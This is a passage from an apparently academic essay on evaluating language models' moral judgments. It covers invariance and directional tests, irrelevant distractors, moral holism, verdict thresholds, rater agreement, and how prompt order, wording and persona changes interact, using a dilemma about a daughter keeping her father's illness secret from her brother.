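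Vavova generalizes this into the principle that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it relies on neither the belief nor the arguments that led to it. She rejects a stricter principle, on which people must revise a belief whenever they lack independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Nobody can prove independently that all her experiences are real, so the stricter principle would lead to doubt about everything. To avoid such doubt, White concluded that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova's weaker principle avoids it without making that allowance.

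Cohen regarded Harvard and Oxford as equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact about the distinction, one group is wrong, and he has no independent reason to think it is the Harvard group, so under the principle he should be less sure of his view. But if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students there adopted his opinions uncritically, while his counterpart at Oxford was dull, Cohen could reasonably have thought himself lucky to have studied at Oxford.

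Suppose the daughter grew up in a family that never discussed illness, and realizes that she would tell her brother at once if the neighbours had raised her. On the evidence view, she should set aside her opinion about the secret and ask whether her family's habits or the neighbours' make people better at judging such matters. If she can find no difference, her confidence should fall. If her family's silence once delayed a diagnosis, she has independent reason to trust the neighbours' way more.

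On the constitutive view, the daughter's upbringing threatens the verdict only if it gave her a false picture of the options or led her to break her own standards. Vavova counts incoherence and the violation of one's own standards as mistakes, so her principle still applies to some cases here. But if the upbringing only made the daughter care more about privacy than the neighbours do, there is no independent truth for her to have missed. Cohen finds it easier to accept that the past shapes our feelings than that it shapes our beliefs, and on this view the daughter's starting values are like feelings in that respect.

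The principle has a gap that matters for long idealizations. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left to reason with, so the principle never requires him to revise. Vavova thinks this is the right result, since a person must take something for granted to evaluate evidence at all. But it also means that the more thoroughly an influence has reshaped someone, the fewer independent grounds that person has for objecting to it. A daughter brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might have no such grounds, but an experimenter does have them, because she can return to the daughter's original values and rerun the deliberation without the brainwasher.

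## Small changes to the facts

Adding the word "hereditary" to the description of the father's heart condition gives the daughter a new reason to tell her brother, while adding "left-sided" probably doesn't. The edits are the same size, and both change the facts $f$, which the endpoint can depend on under all three views of idealization. An experimenter therefore has to decide for each factual edit whether the verdict should change.

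### Invariance tests and directional tests

Programmers often have to test software without knowing the correct output. They can still check how its outputs relate to each other, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1 can check that a program gives the same sine for 1 and for π − 1.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language software with a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output, while a directional expectation test makes one that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Many of their examples involve programs that rate text as positive or negative. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not affect the rating, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive.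 Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. Neither test requires knowing the right rating for the original tweet, which makes the approach attractive for moral questions.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test items slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. One item pairs photographs with the claim that two similarly coloured dogs are face to face in one of them, and replacing "two" with "three" makes the claim false. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because that would bias the set towards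 that model's quirks. They also warn that passing proves little, because nobody can write every possible edit near a given case.

Both kinds of test are now used with large language models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to them, and Libert and colleagues combine invariance and responsiveness in one score. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) does more to control for the edit itself. It pairs each moral item with a non-moral one that has the same scenario and the same edit, and compares how much the edit changes a model's behaviour in each. The edit changed behaviour more for the moral item in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt format, and less in none. In the other 17, an experimenter who tested only the moral items could have mistaken a general reaction to the edit for moral sensitivity.

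### Thirty stories and thirty pictures

For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures from databases that psychologists use to study emotion. A third of each were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one neutral story, "you" untangle an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man at a train station grabs your sleeve. The researchers removed stories with a moral lesson. They also removed stories about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties.

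They put each story in front of dilemmas from three collections. The largest, MoralChoice, has 687 clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones. The others were 500 questions about whether an everyday action is wrong and 250 posts from the Reddit forum. For MoralChoice, they measured how likely a model was to choose the action that follows a moral rule over one that breaks it, averaging over both orders of the options. The results for the clear cases were:

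| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The study's headline result is that Llama's figure fell by about 30 points, but a neutral story alone lowered it by 20. Most of the drop came from having any unrelated story in the prompt, and only about nine points came from the story's unpleasantness. For Qwen, the whole drop came from the unpleasantness. The figure for GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four, hardly changed.

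The largest shift in the tables is in the Reddit results, where Qwen's average probability of blaming the poster alone fell from 48.5% with no story to about 23% after a pleasant or neutral one and 12.4% after an unpleasant one. The pictures, which the researchers tried on only two models, moved the MoralChoice averages by about two points at most. All these figures are averages over many cases, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, especially in the ambiguous cases, where there is room to move both ways.

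The stories may have been relevant to the question the models were answering. The MoralChoice prompt included the question "Which of the following would you do?" One passage of Qwen's written reasoning suggested that the user might be in a bad mood after living with a messy roommate. A bad mood is quite good evidence about what someone would do, even though it is poor evidence about what they should do.

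Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context cut the loss an unpleasant story caused in Qwen from 12 points to two, but slightly increased the loss in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen reason before answering cut its loss from seven points to one in a smaller set of 50 cases.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argued that standard tests make models look better than they are by pointing out the morally relevant features in advance, and wrote cases that hide those features among irrelevant details. The follow-up by Kilov and colleagues, which used the same 30 stories among its distractions, reached a much more optimistic conclusion, because the models' lists stayed similar in content even when they changed in length.

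That doesn't show that the models' verdicts would have stayed the same. In the Reddit experiment, the stories shifted the models' verdicts but barely changed the moral values in their explanations. A model can evidently mention the same considerations and still reach the opposite verdict.

### Certifying a fact as irrelevant

Nearly all moral philosophers accept some version of supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. A second act that matched the first in the amount stolen, the trust betrayed, the consequences and everything else would also have to be wrong.

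Supervenience supports invariance when nothing about the case has changed, but it can't show that a detail is irrelevant. Once any fact differs, even the weather, it allows the verdict to differ too. A table with a verdict for every possible state of the world would satisfy supervenience, but every row would list the weather alongside the father's wish, with nothing to show which of them mattered.

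Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons adds a further difficulty, because on his view a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may count for or against making it, depending on the company. Other facts can enable, defeat or intensify a reason.

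Suppose the father told his daughter about his condition on a Thursday. The day is normally irrelevant, but if her brother leaves on Friday for six months on a ship with no phone, Thursday is her last chance to tell him. An experimenter who judged the weekday irrelevant in the original story would be wrong to assume it is still irrelevant in the new one.

It is tempting to conclude that holism rules out invariance tests altogether, but it only makes them local. Let $V$ be the correct verdict, $c$ the rest of the case, and $i$ and $i'$ two versions of a detail. An invariance test assumes

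$$V(c, i) = V(c, i')$$

for one particular $c$. Holism implies that the two sides might differ for some other $c$, which is compatible with their being equal here. Kilov and colleagues relied on this when they had a model add details that could matter morally in other circumstances but not in the case at hand.

Holism does rule out checking a detail once and then treating it as irrelevant in every case. Shaw and colleagues screened their 30 stories in isolation and then combined each with all 1,367 MoralChoice cases, for a total of 41,010 pairings. The drunk man at the station has no bearing on whether to cheat in an exam, but he might be relevant to whether to approach a stranger who has collapsed in the street, since the earlier encounter could be a reason for caution.

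A defender of holism could reply that we can never finally rule out a detail, even in a single case, because some unmentioned fact might make it matter. Some philosophers sympathetic to Dancy think that considerations can have a default status, so that only departures from it need explaining. On this view, the experimenter can treat the weekday as irrelevant until someone names a fact that makes it matter. If a model's verdict changes with the weekday and its stated reason is that the brother may be about to travel, the experimenter can add that he will be at home all month and run the case again. If the verdict still depends on the weekday, the brother's travels were not the real cause.

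In the symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses a weaker form of holism, on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. If he is right, experimenters can use a directional test based on such suffering in any case, because adding an animal's pain should never count in favor of an act. If strong holism is right and no reason always counts the same way, they would have to check even that test case by case.

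### From a 1% chance to a 60% chance

Some facts matter by degrees. Suppose the father's heart condition has damaged his kidneys, and his son is the only person who might be able to donate one. The son can't be tested unless someone tells him about the illness. Let $p$ be the chance that he could donate and $B$ the weight of a successful donation. Let $K$ be the amount by which the father's confidence outweighs the brother's wish to visit. Then the daughter should tell her brother when

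$$pB > K, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{K}{B}$$

If $B$ is five times $K$, the threshold is 20%, so she should keep quiet at 1% and tell him at 60%. An experimenter who raises $p$ from 1% to 60% one percentage point at a time takes 59 steps, and the verdict has to change on at least one of them. If a test required the verdict to stay the same at every step, a deliberator could pass only by giving the same verdict at 1% and 60%, which would mean ignoring the chance of a donation.

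The exact location of the switch may still be arbitrary. If the daughter's values imply only that a donation matters between four and ten times as much as $K$, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 25%, and switching at 12% fits her values as well as switching at 22%. A constitutive theorist can accept that. An evidence theorist may insist that there is an exact threshold nobody knows, but mistakes near it do little harm. If the true threshold is 20%, keeping quiet at 21% loses only $0.05K$. Keeping quiet at 60% loses $2K$, 40 times as much, but a flip rate counts the two mistakes equally.

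Random seeds and wording should also have their largest effects near the threshold, where a slight change in the weight given to each reason can change the verdict. Suppose each run has its own threshold, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. The first row of results below shows the share of runs that would end in "tell him", and the second shows the share for an invented model that switches erratically.

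| Chance of a donation | 1% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a threshold | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Erratic model | 10% | 70% | 20% | 80% | 30% | 90% |

Libert and colleagues' monotonicity score separates the two. Apart from a correction for sampling noise, it divides the net change between the ends of the scale by the total movement along the way:

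$$M = \frac{|\bar p_J - \bar p_1|}{\sum_{j=1}^{J-1} |\bar p_{j+1} - \bar p_j|}$$

Here $\bar p_j$ is the share of runs choosing the action at level $j$ of $J$ levels. The model with a threshold scores 100/100 = 1, and the erratic one scores 80/280, or about 0.29. Real models scored at least 0.9 in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dilemma. In one dilemma, a support agent could recommend a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less and less often up to the fourth of five prices, then more often at the fifth.

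A high $M$ is not enough to make a threshold defensible. The score uses averages over paraphrases, so a model that switches at 5% under one wording and 50% under another can still produce a smooth average. The experimenter should therefore locate the switch separately for each wording. The score also does not measure the direction of the change. A model that became steadily more secretive as the chance of a donation rose would get a perfect 1, so the experimenter also needs a directional test.

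The threshold should also move when the other reasons change. If the father asked for secrecy only half-heartedly, so that $K$ is half as large, the model should switch at about 10% instead of 20%. A model that switches at 20% in both cases is probably reacting to the number alone.

Switching back can be legitimate if the scale changes two things at once. A higher chance of a donation might also put the brother under more pressure to have an operation he doesn't want, and the daughter could reasonably think this pressure eventually outweighs the benefit. To avoid such cases, Libert and colleagues apply the score only where one morally relevant quantity increases and everything else stays the same.

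### Choosing which facts to change

Experimenters usually rely on raters to decide which facts are relevant, so the quality of the ratings matters a great deal. Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every edit passes. Of the 100 edited posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva had checked, including ones with trivial details or persuasive cues added, one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 and the other in eight. They gave the same answer on 75, which sounds respectable. But two people flagging posts at random at those rates would agree on about 76. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

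$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.82 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two raters' judgments don't help identify which edits are faulty.

Small samples are another weakness. Kilov and colleagues stopped after two experts had checked 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. Even if the experts had found no faulty cases among the 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, or about 95 faulty cases in a set of 1,000.

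A sounder procedure for the daughter's dilemma would go like this:

1. Write the edits before seeing any model's verdicts, as Gardner and colleagues recommend.
2. Show each edit inside its own case to several raters who work independently and have different moral outlooks. At least one should think that the father's wish settles the matter, and at least one that the brother has a right to know.
3. Ask whether the edit gives a reason to tell him, a reason to keep quiet, or neither, and what further fact would change the answer. Add a line to the case that rules that fact out.
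4. Report kappa along with raw agreement, and keep the disputed edits in a separate group.
5. Match each irrelevant edit with a relevant one of similar length, in the same place in the text.

For the last step, the experimenter could pair "The clinic is on Mill Street" with "The condition is often inherited", then run the original and both edited versions many times and compare how far each added sentence shifts the share of "tell him" verdicts. If the street sentence shifts it by two points and the inheritance sentence by 30, the model is responding to the content. If both shift it by 15, the model may be reacting to any added sentence. A model that always gives the same answer fails the half of the test that adds a relevant fact.

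The experimenter should expect the relevant edit to shift verdicts in the right direction, and require a reversal only when the raters agree that the new fact settles the matter. A good reason to tell the brother may still be too weak to outweigh keeping the father's confidence. The verdict rate for the original case should also be some way from 0% and 100%, or there may be no room for a shift to show.

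Each view calls for a different way of handling disputed edits. Suppose half the raters think it matters that the brother lives abroad and half think it doesn't. An evidence theorist should investigate whether it matters before using the edit as a test. A constitutive theorist should ask the daughter, since the endpoint is supposed to express her values. On the decision-rule view, the disagreement is a reason for caution, and settling it by majority vote would hide it.

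## Why a result about one kind of change says little about another

If an experimenter runs the daughter's dilemma a thousand times with different seeds and gets "keep quiet" every time, the procedure is steady under reruns. But reversing the order of the two considerations may still produce the opposite verdict, and more reruns in the original order would not reveal this.

### Three toy procedures

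Three very simple procedures show how completely the tests can come apart:

- First-reason sides with whichever consideration comes first.
- Coin-tosser weighs every consideration, takes no notice of their order, and tosses a coin when they balance exactly.
- Double-trigger recommends telling the brother only if the question says "hide" and his wish to visit also comes first. Otherwise it recommends silence.

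The table shows how often each would flip on a set of dilemmas like the daughter's, assuming one in five of them is an exact tie for Coin-tosser.

| Procedure | Rerun | Reversed order | New wording | New order and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-reason | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Coin-tosser | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Double-trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ranking the procedures by their stability on reruns would put First-reason above Coin-tosser, even though First-reason is more sensitive to order. Coin-tosser's 10% rate of change under reversal is only its noise floor, the rate at which its answers change on reruns anyway. Double-trigger passes every test that makes one change at a time.

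Double-trigger may look contrived, but any procedure with a threshold can behave like it. Suppose the case for silence starts 3 points ahead, and the word "hide" and the reversed order each cost it 2 points:

$$\text{lead} = 3 - 2h - 2r$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the question says "hide" and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is 1 if the order is reversed and 0 otherwise. Either change alone leaves silence ahead by 1 point, so the verdict stays the same. Together they put it 1 point behind, which flips the verdict. The effects only add up, yet testing each change separately shows no flips. Comparing how often each verdict appears over many runs would often reveal the effects, since a shorter lead usually means a less lopsided split. It would not help with a model that gives the same verdict every time until the lead reaches zero.

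This matters for the decision-rule view, which relies on the spread of verdicts across a sample of runs. If the sample changes only one thing at a time, Double-trigger gives the same verdict in every run. If the sample includes all four combinations in equal numbers, a quarter of the runs end in "tell him".

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found something close to Double-trigger in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They took multiple-choice questions about logical reasoning that the model answered correctly with the options in each of four orders, then reworded the questions and tested the same four orders again. 32 rewordings led to a wrong answer in at least one order. Of these, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. An experimenter who used only one order would have found about nine of the 32 on average.

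### No unit for the size of a change

Flip rates for different kinds of change aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the specific changes the experimenter chose. If a model flips 5% of its verdicts when the considerations are reordered and 15% when its persona changes, it isn't necessarily three times as sensitive to persona. The experimenter chose how far to shuffle the considerations and which personas to use. Replacing a doctor with a nurse might flip 2% of the verdicts, and replacing a doctor with a monk might flip 40%.

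It is often clear which of two changes of the same kind is larger. In a list of ten considerations, swapping two neighbours reverses the order of one pair, while reversing the whole list reverses all 45 pairs. For changes in wording, an experimenter can count the edited words. But no rule converts reversed pairs into edited words, or either of them into personas. Word counts can't serve as a common measure, because a full reversal can move every sentence without altering a word, and the persona "You are a monk" adds only four words.

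*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by testing four models on perturbations of graded strength. The level at which a model broke down depended on the family of perturbation. Grading helps because it covers a range of strengths instead of a single arbitrary one, but the third level in one family may not be as strong as the third level in another.

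The number of versions tested also affects the result. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of flipping a verdict, one rewording flips the verdict in about 5% of dilemmas, but 20 rewordings flip it at least once in about 64%. A researcher who counts any flip across 20 rewordings but tests only one reversal of order will make verdicts look far more sensitive to wording than to order, even if a single change of either kind is equally likely to flip them.

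Effects are easier to put in a common unit. In the version where the brother might be able to donate a kidney, suppose the model switches to "tell him" when the chance of a donation reaches 20%. If the word "hide" lowers this threshold to 15% and reversing the considerations lowers it to 8%, the effects are 5 and 12 percentage points on the same scale. Huang (2026) does something similar in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, with ten recent models and 20 dilemmas. Each model rated the acceptability of both courses of action on graded scales, and Huang then measured, in units of those ratings, how far the form of a yes-or-no question shifted the verdict.

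These units still don't measure the size of the change. Calling a reordering and a new persona equally large because they move a model's verdicts equally far would be circular, since the model would then be equally sensitive to both by definition. An experimenter could avoid this by using a reference group. For example, she could choose a reordering and a rewording that each shift people's verdicts by five points, then test a model on both. This would answer the narrower question of whether the model is more sensitive to one of them than people are.

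### Paraphrases and reordered answers

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tried seven kinds of change on the same questions. They tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of factual questions and three sets about opinions and values, including items from the World Values Survey. Consistency is the share of versions of a question that received the most common answer. The models ran at temperature zero, and the averages were:

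| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| New answer labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| New layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Reordered answer options | 0.49 | 0.33 |

These models gave fairly stable answers under paraphrase but very unstable ones when the order of the options changed, so a researcher who tested only one of these changes would have misjudged their overall stability.

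The relative effects of the seven kinds of change also differed between models and between sets of questions. For example, reordering the options affected Qwen less than the other three models. If the relative effects had been the same for every model, the statistic for that interaction would have been around 18, but it was 617. If they had been the same for all six sets of questions, the equivalent statistic would have been around 30, but it was 588.

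The consistency of 0.49 on factual questions, in the bottom row of the table, is suspiciously low. The most common answer to a question must turn up at least as often as the correct one, so average consistency can never be lower than average accuracy. The models therefore got at most 49% right once the options moved. Even models of modest size usually do better than that on the school science questions in ARC, one of the three factual sets. These models may have been very small, with answers that depended heavily on the position of the options. Or the scoring may have followed the letters instead of the answers they stood for, which would make a model that kept the same answer look inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through a shuffle "when one exists", which leaves it unclear how they handled the opinion questions. The statistics they list for each set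 of questions are also identical to those for Gemma alone, which suggests a copying error.

Large effects of option order are plausible, since Wasson and colleagues found that swapping two wrongs often changed a model's ranking of moral principles. But the comparison holds without the bottom row. On opinion questions, consistency was 0.93 with near-synonyms and 0.74 with a new layout. Opinion questions were less stable than factual ones by 13 points with a new layout and by less than one point with near-synonyms.

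Kamal and colleagues shuffled only the answers, so their results don't cover the order of considerations. A model could be strongly biased towards option A and still weigh two reasons the same way whichever came first.

### Training away one kind of flip

If one general trait lay behind all these sensitivities, training that reduced one should reduce the rest. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments, but their paper, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, also provides a test of this prediction. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and had a small Gemma model write eight competing arguments for each prompt. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded the winners.

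On 680 ambiguous cases that the model had not seen in training, swapping the two options flipped its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after. But on 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. A larger model re-scored the same replies and put the shares at 54.3% and 58.6%. The two sets of scores differ so much in level that only the direction of the change deserves much trust.

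Accepting a framing is not quite the same as changing the verdict when the framing changes. A closer measure of verdict changes is how often the model sides with the narrator in both versions of a story, one told by each party. This happened in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after, which is practically no change.

Even the fall in order flips may partly reflect less random variation, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and their verdicts could differ between the two orders by chance. A model that ignored order would show the same fall if its less common verdict dropped from 7.8% to 3.4% of runs. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the trained model was more decisive in general, so some of the gain probably comes from less variation between seeds rather than less sensitivity to order.

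The improvement didn't carry over to another task involving order either. When the trained model judged which of two arguments written by people was better, swapping their order changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The training had scored such flips as ties, so it didn't directly reward the model for judging more consistently.

Giving the original model four worked examples produced a sharper contrast. With examples chosen to discourage bias, order flips fell to 2.1% while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. With examples chosen at random, the figures were 4.3% and 81.4%. Anyone who checked only the order of the options would have concluded that both sets of examples worked well, and would have missed the rise in acceptance of the user's framing.

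Extra reasoning can also reduce one bias without removing another. Huang found that at the highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring options in a particular position but still favoured a particular answer word.

### Close dilemmas and steady models

Results about different kinds of change are partly related. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the dilemmas whose verdicts vary most on rerun also flip more often after editing. The flips caused by their surface edits were concentrated in a minority of fragile dilemmas. Each dilemma had 12 chances to flip, from three edits and four models, at an average rate of 7.5%. If the flips had fallen at random, 39% of the dilemmas would never have flipped, but 59% never did.

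Hu and colleagues offer stronger evidence of a link. They fitted a formula to predict which rewordings would turn a right answer wrong, then tested it on new questions and a new kind of rewording. When comparing a rewording that caused an error with one that did not, the formula rated the first as riskier 95% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 4 31B. Two of its three inputs describe the model's internal response to the new wording, so they can't be measured without running the model on that wording. The third is how far the correct answer leads the next-highest-scoring answer before any rewording. For Qwen, ranking by that lead alone was right 87% of the time.

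The importance of the lead suggests how a dilemma's tendency to flip can carry over from one kind of change to another while a model's does not. A flip requires a close dilemma, where the lead is small, and a strong enough push. Closeness is a property of the dilemma, at least for a given model, and it matters whatever the experimenter changes. The strength of the push depends on how the model responds to that particular kind of change.

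Suppose ten dilemmas have leads of 1 to 10 points, and four invented models differ in how strongly reruns and reversals push them:

| Model | Flips on rerun | Flips on reversal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| B | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| D | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In every model, the closest dilemmas flip first, so a dilemma that flips under the weaker change also flips under the stronger one. If a dilemma flips on rerun, that is a good reason to expect it to flip on reversal. But across the four models, the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so knowing that a model rarely flips on rerun doesn't help predict how it will handle a reversal.

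Huang's formula gives a smoother version of the same idea. If $\theta$ is the model's own rating of a course of action relative to the alternative, $m$ is the pull of the question's form and $s$ is how gradually the verdict responds, then

$$P(\text{endorse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

The sign of the effect depends on which way the form pulls, and its size depends on how balanced the dilemma is. With $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, the model endorses the action in a perfectly balanced dilemma ($\theta = 0$) 88% of the time under one form and 12% under the other. At $\theta = 0.8$, the same pull leaves the rate above 99% under both forms.

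Real models fit this picture fairly well. Across the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested, steadiness on rerun had almost no correlation with sensitivity to persona. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, two kinds of edit even rank the models in opposite orders:

| Model | Viewpoint edits | Persuasion edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 10.6% |
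| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.2% | 10.0% |

The results from these four models show that resisting one kind of edit doesn't guarantee resisting the other. But four models are too few to establish that the two sensitivities generally diverge, and the persuasion rates are close together.

Even if both results depended on how close the dilemma was, we would expect some dilemmas to withstand surface edits but flip under viewpoint edits, as 37.9% did, if viewpoint edits had a stronger effect. Better evidence of independence would be dilemmas that flipped under the weaker change and withstood the stronger one. Some such cases are likely because a change can favor one side. For example, a sentence that makes the narrator look worse can't flip a verdict that already blames only him.

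Training studies give mixed evidence about whether making a model stable under one kind of change also makes it stable under similar ones. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to agree with their own majority answer across several versions of a prompt, and agreement also improved on formats left out of the training. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) got less encouraging results when they trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 from new kinds of task. One method penalized a model for responding differently to equivalent prompts. In the two Llama models, it reduced these differences more than any other method on familiar tasks, but it lost this advantage on new ones. With every method they tried, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40–57% of performance.

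Stability may therefore extend to a new prompt format more easily than to a new task. Both studies varied only how a prompt presented its task, so they give no reason to expect stability across prompts to extend to personas.

### Testing several changes together

Before running an experiment, the experimenter should write down which argument of $F(v, f, o, w, r)$ each edit is meant to change and whether it changes anything else. Otherwise it is easy to attribute an effect to the wrong kind of change. For example, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's viewpoint edits also changed the answer labels.

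Every class of change needs testing on the same dilemmas, and the model must be near a tie on enough of them. Huang shows why a small effect can be ambiguous. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so its small response to the form of the question is a sign of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, and its average response seems to have been small because two substantial effects in opposite directions offset each other. An experimenter who tested wording on close dilemmas and order on easy ones would probably conclude that wording matters more, whether or not it does.

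Different kinds of change share no common scale, so the best available way to match them is to test each kind at several strengths, with the same number of versions at each strength. This gives a curve for each kind. Changes of order might range from swapping two neighbouring items to reversing the whole list, and changes of role from a nurse to a monk. If people's verdicts are available, the experimenter can also choose strengths that shift those verdicts equally.

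Changes also need testing in combination, because separate tests can miss a joint effect, as Double-trigger shows. Huang's results show that a single test can also combine two effects and hide both. Switching from "Do you approve?" to "Do you oppose?" changes both which answer word goes with an action and whether supporting that action means affirming or rejecting the question. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, seemed almost unaffected by the switch, with a pull of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied everything separately, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, which a pull towards the word "no" had probably masked in the original test.

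A study can vary several things and still leave gaps. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, altered models' internal activity to see whether they would take more risks or only describe themselves as risk-takers. To check that their results didn't depend on one set-up, they used four personas, three ranges of layers within the model and three ways of constructing the alteration. A full crossing has $4 \times 3 \times 3 = 36$ conditions, and they ran 20:

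- 12 conditions combined every persona with every range of layers, using the standard construction.
- Eight conditions combined every persona with the two other constructions, using the widest range of layers.

The 16 missing conditions are those that combine a non-standard construction with a narrower range. If a result failed only when both changed, this grid could not show it. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the grid an "additive union, not a full crossing". Twelve well-chosen conditions would have included every pair of settings at least once, though separating their effects cleanly would take more conditions.

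The grid also shows how hard it is to match strengths. Narrower ranges covered fewer layers, so the alteration was weaker overall, and the narrowest range had about 61% of the widest one's effect. Kocielnik and colleagues deliberately did not correct for this, because a researcher who chose a narrower range would in practice be using a weaker alteration too. Comparisons between ranges therefore reflect differences in strength as well as location.

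Researchers could test every combination of changes to the daughter's dilemma. Two orders, two wordings, two personas and two versions of an irrelevant fact make 16 combinations. Running each one 100 times with different seeds takes 1,600 runs per dilemma, which is easy with a model but impractical with people. The changes may well interact little. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva combined their edits with different answer formats, switching to free-form advice had much the same effect whichever edit they had made, but they had to test the combinations to find this out.

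Conclusions should therefore name the classes of change they cover. A single robustness score depends on which classes go into the average. Kamal and colleagues report overall consistency of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions. Excluding reordered options would raise these scores to 0.91 and 0.86. A paper could more usefully report, for example, that reversing the considerations moved the share of "tell him" verdicts by 12 points, that using the word "hide" moved it by three, that both together moved it by 25, and that the experiment did not vary the persona.
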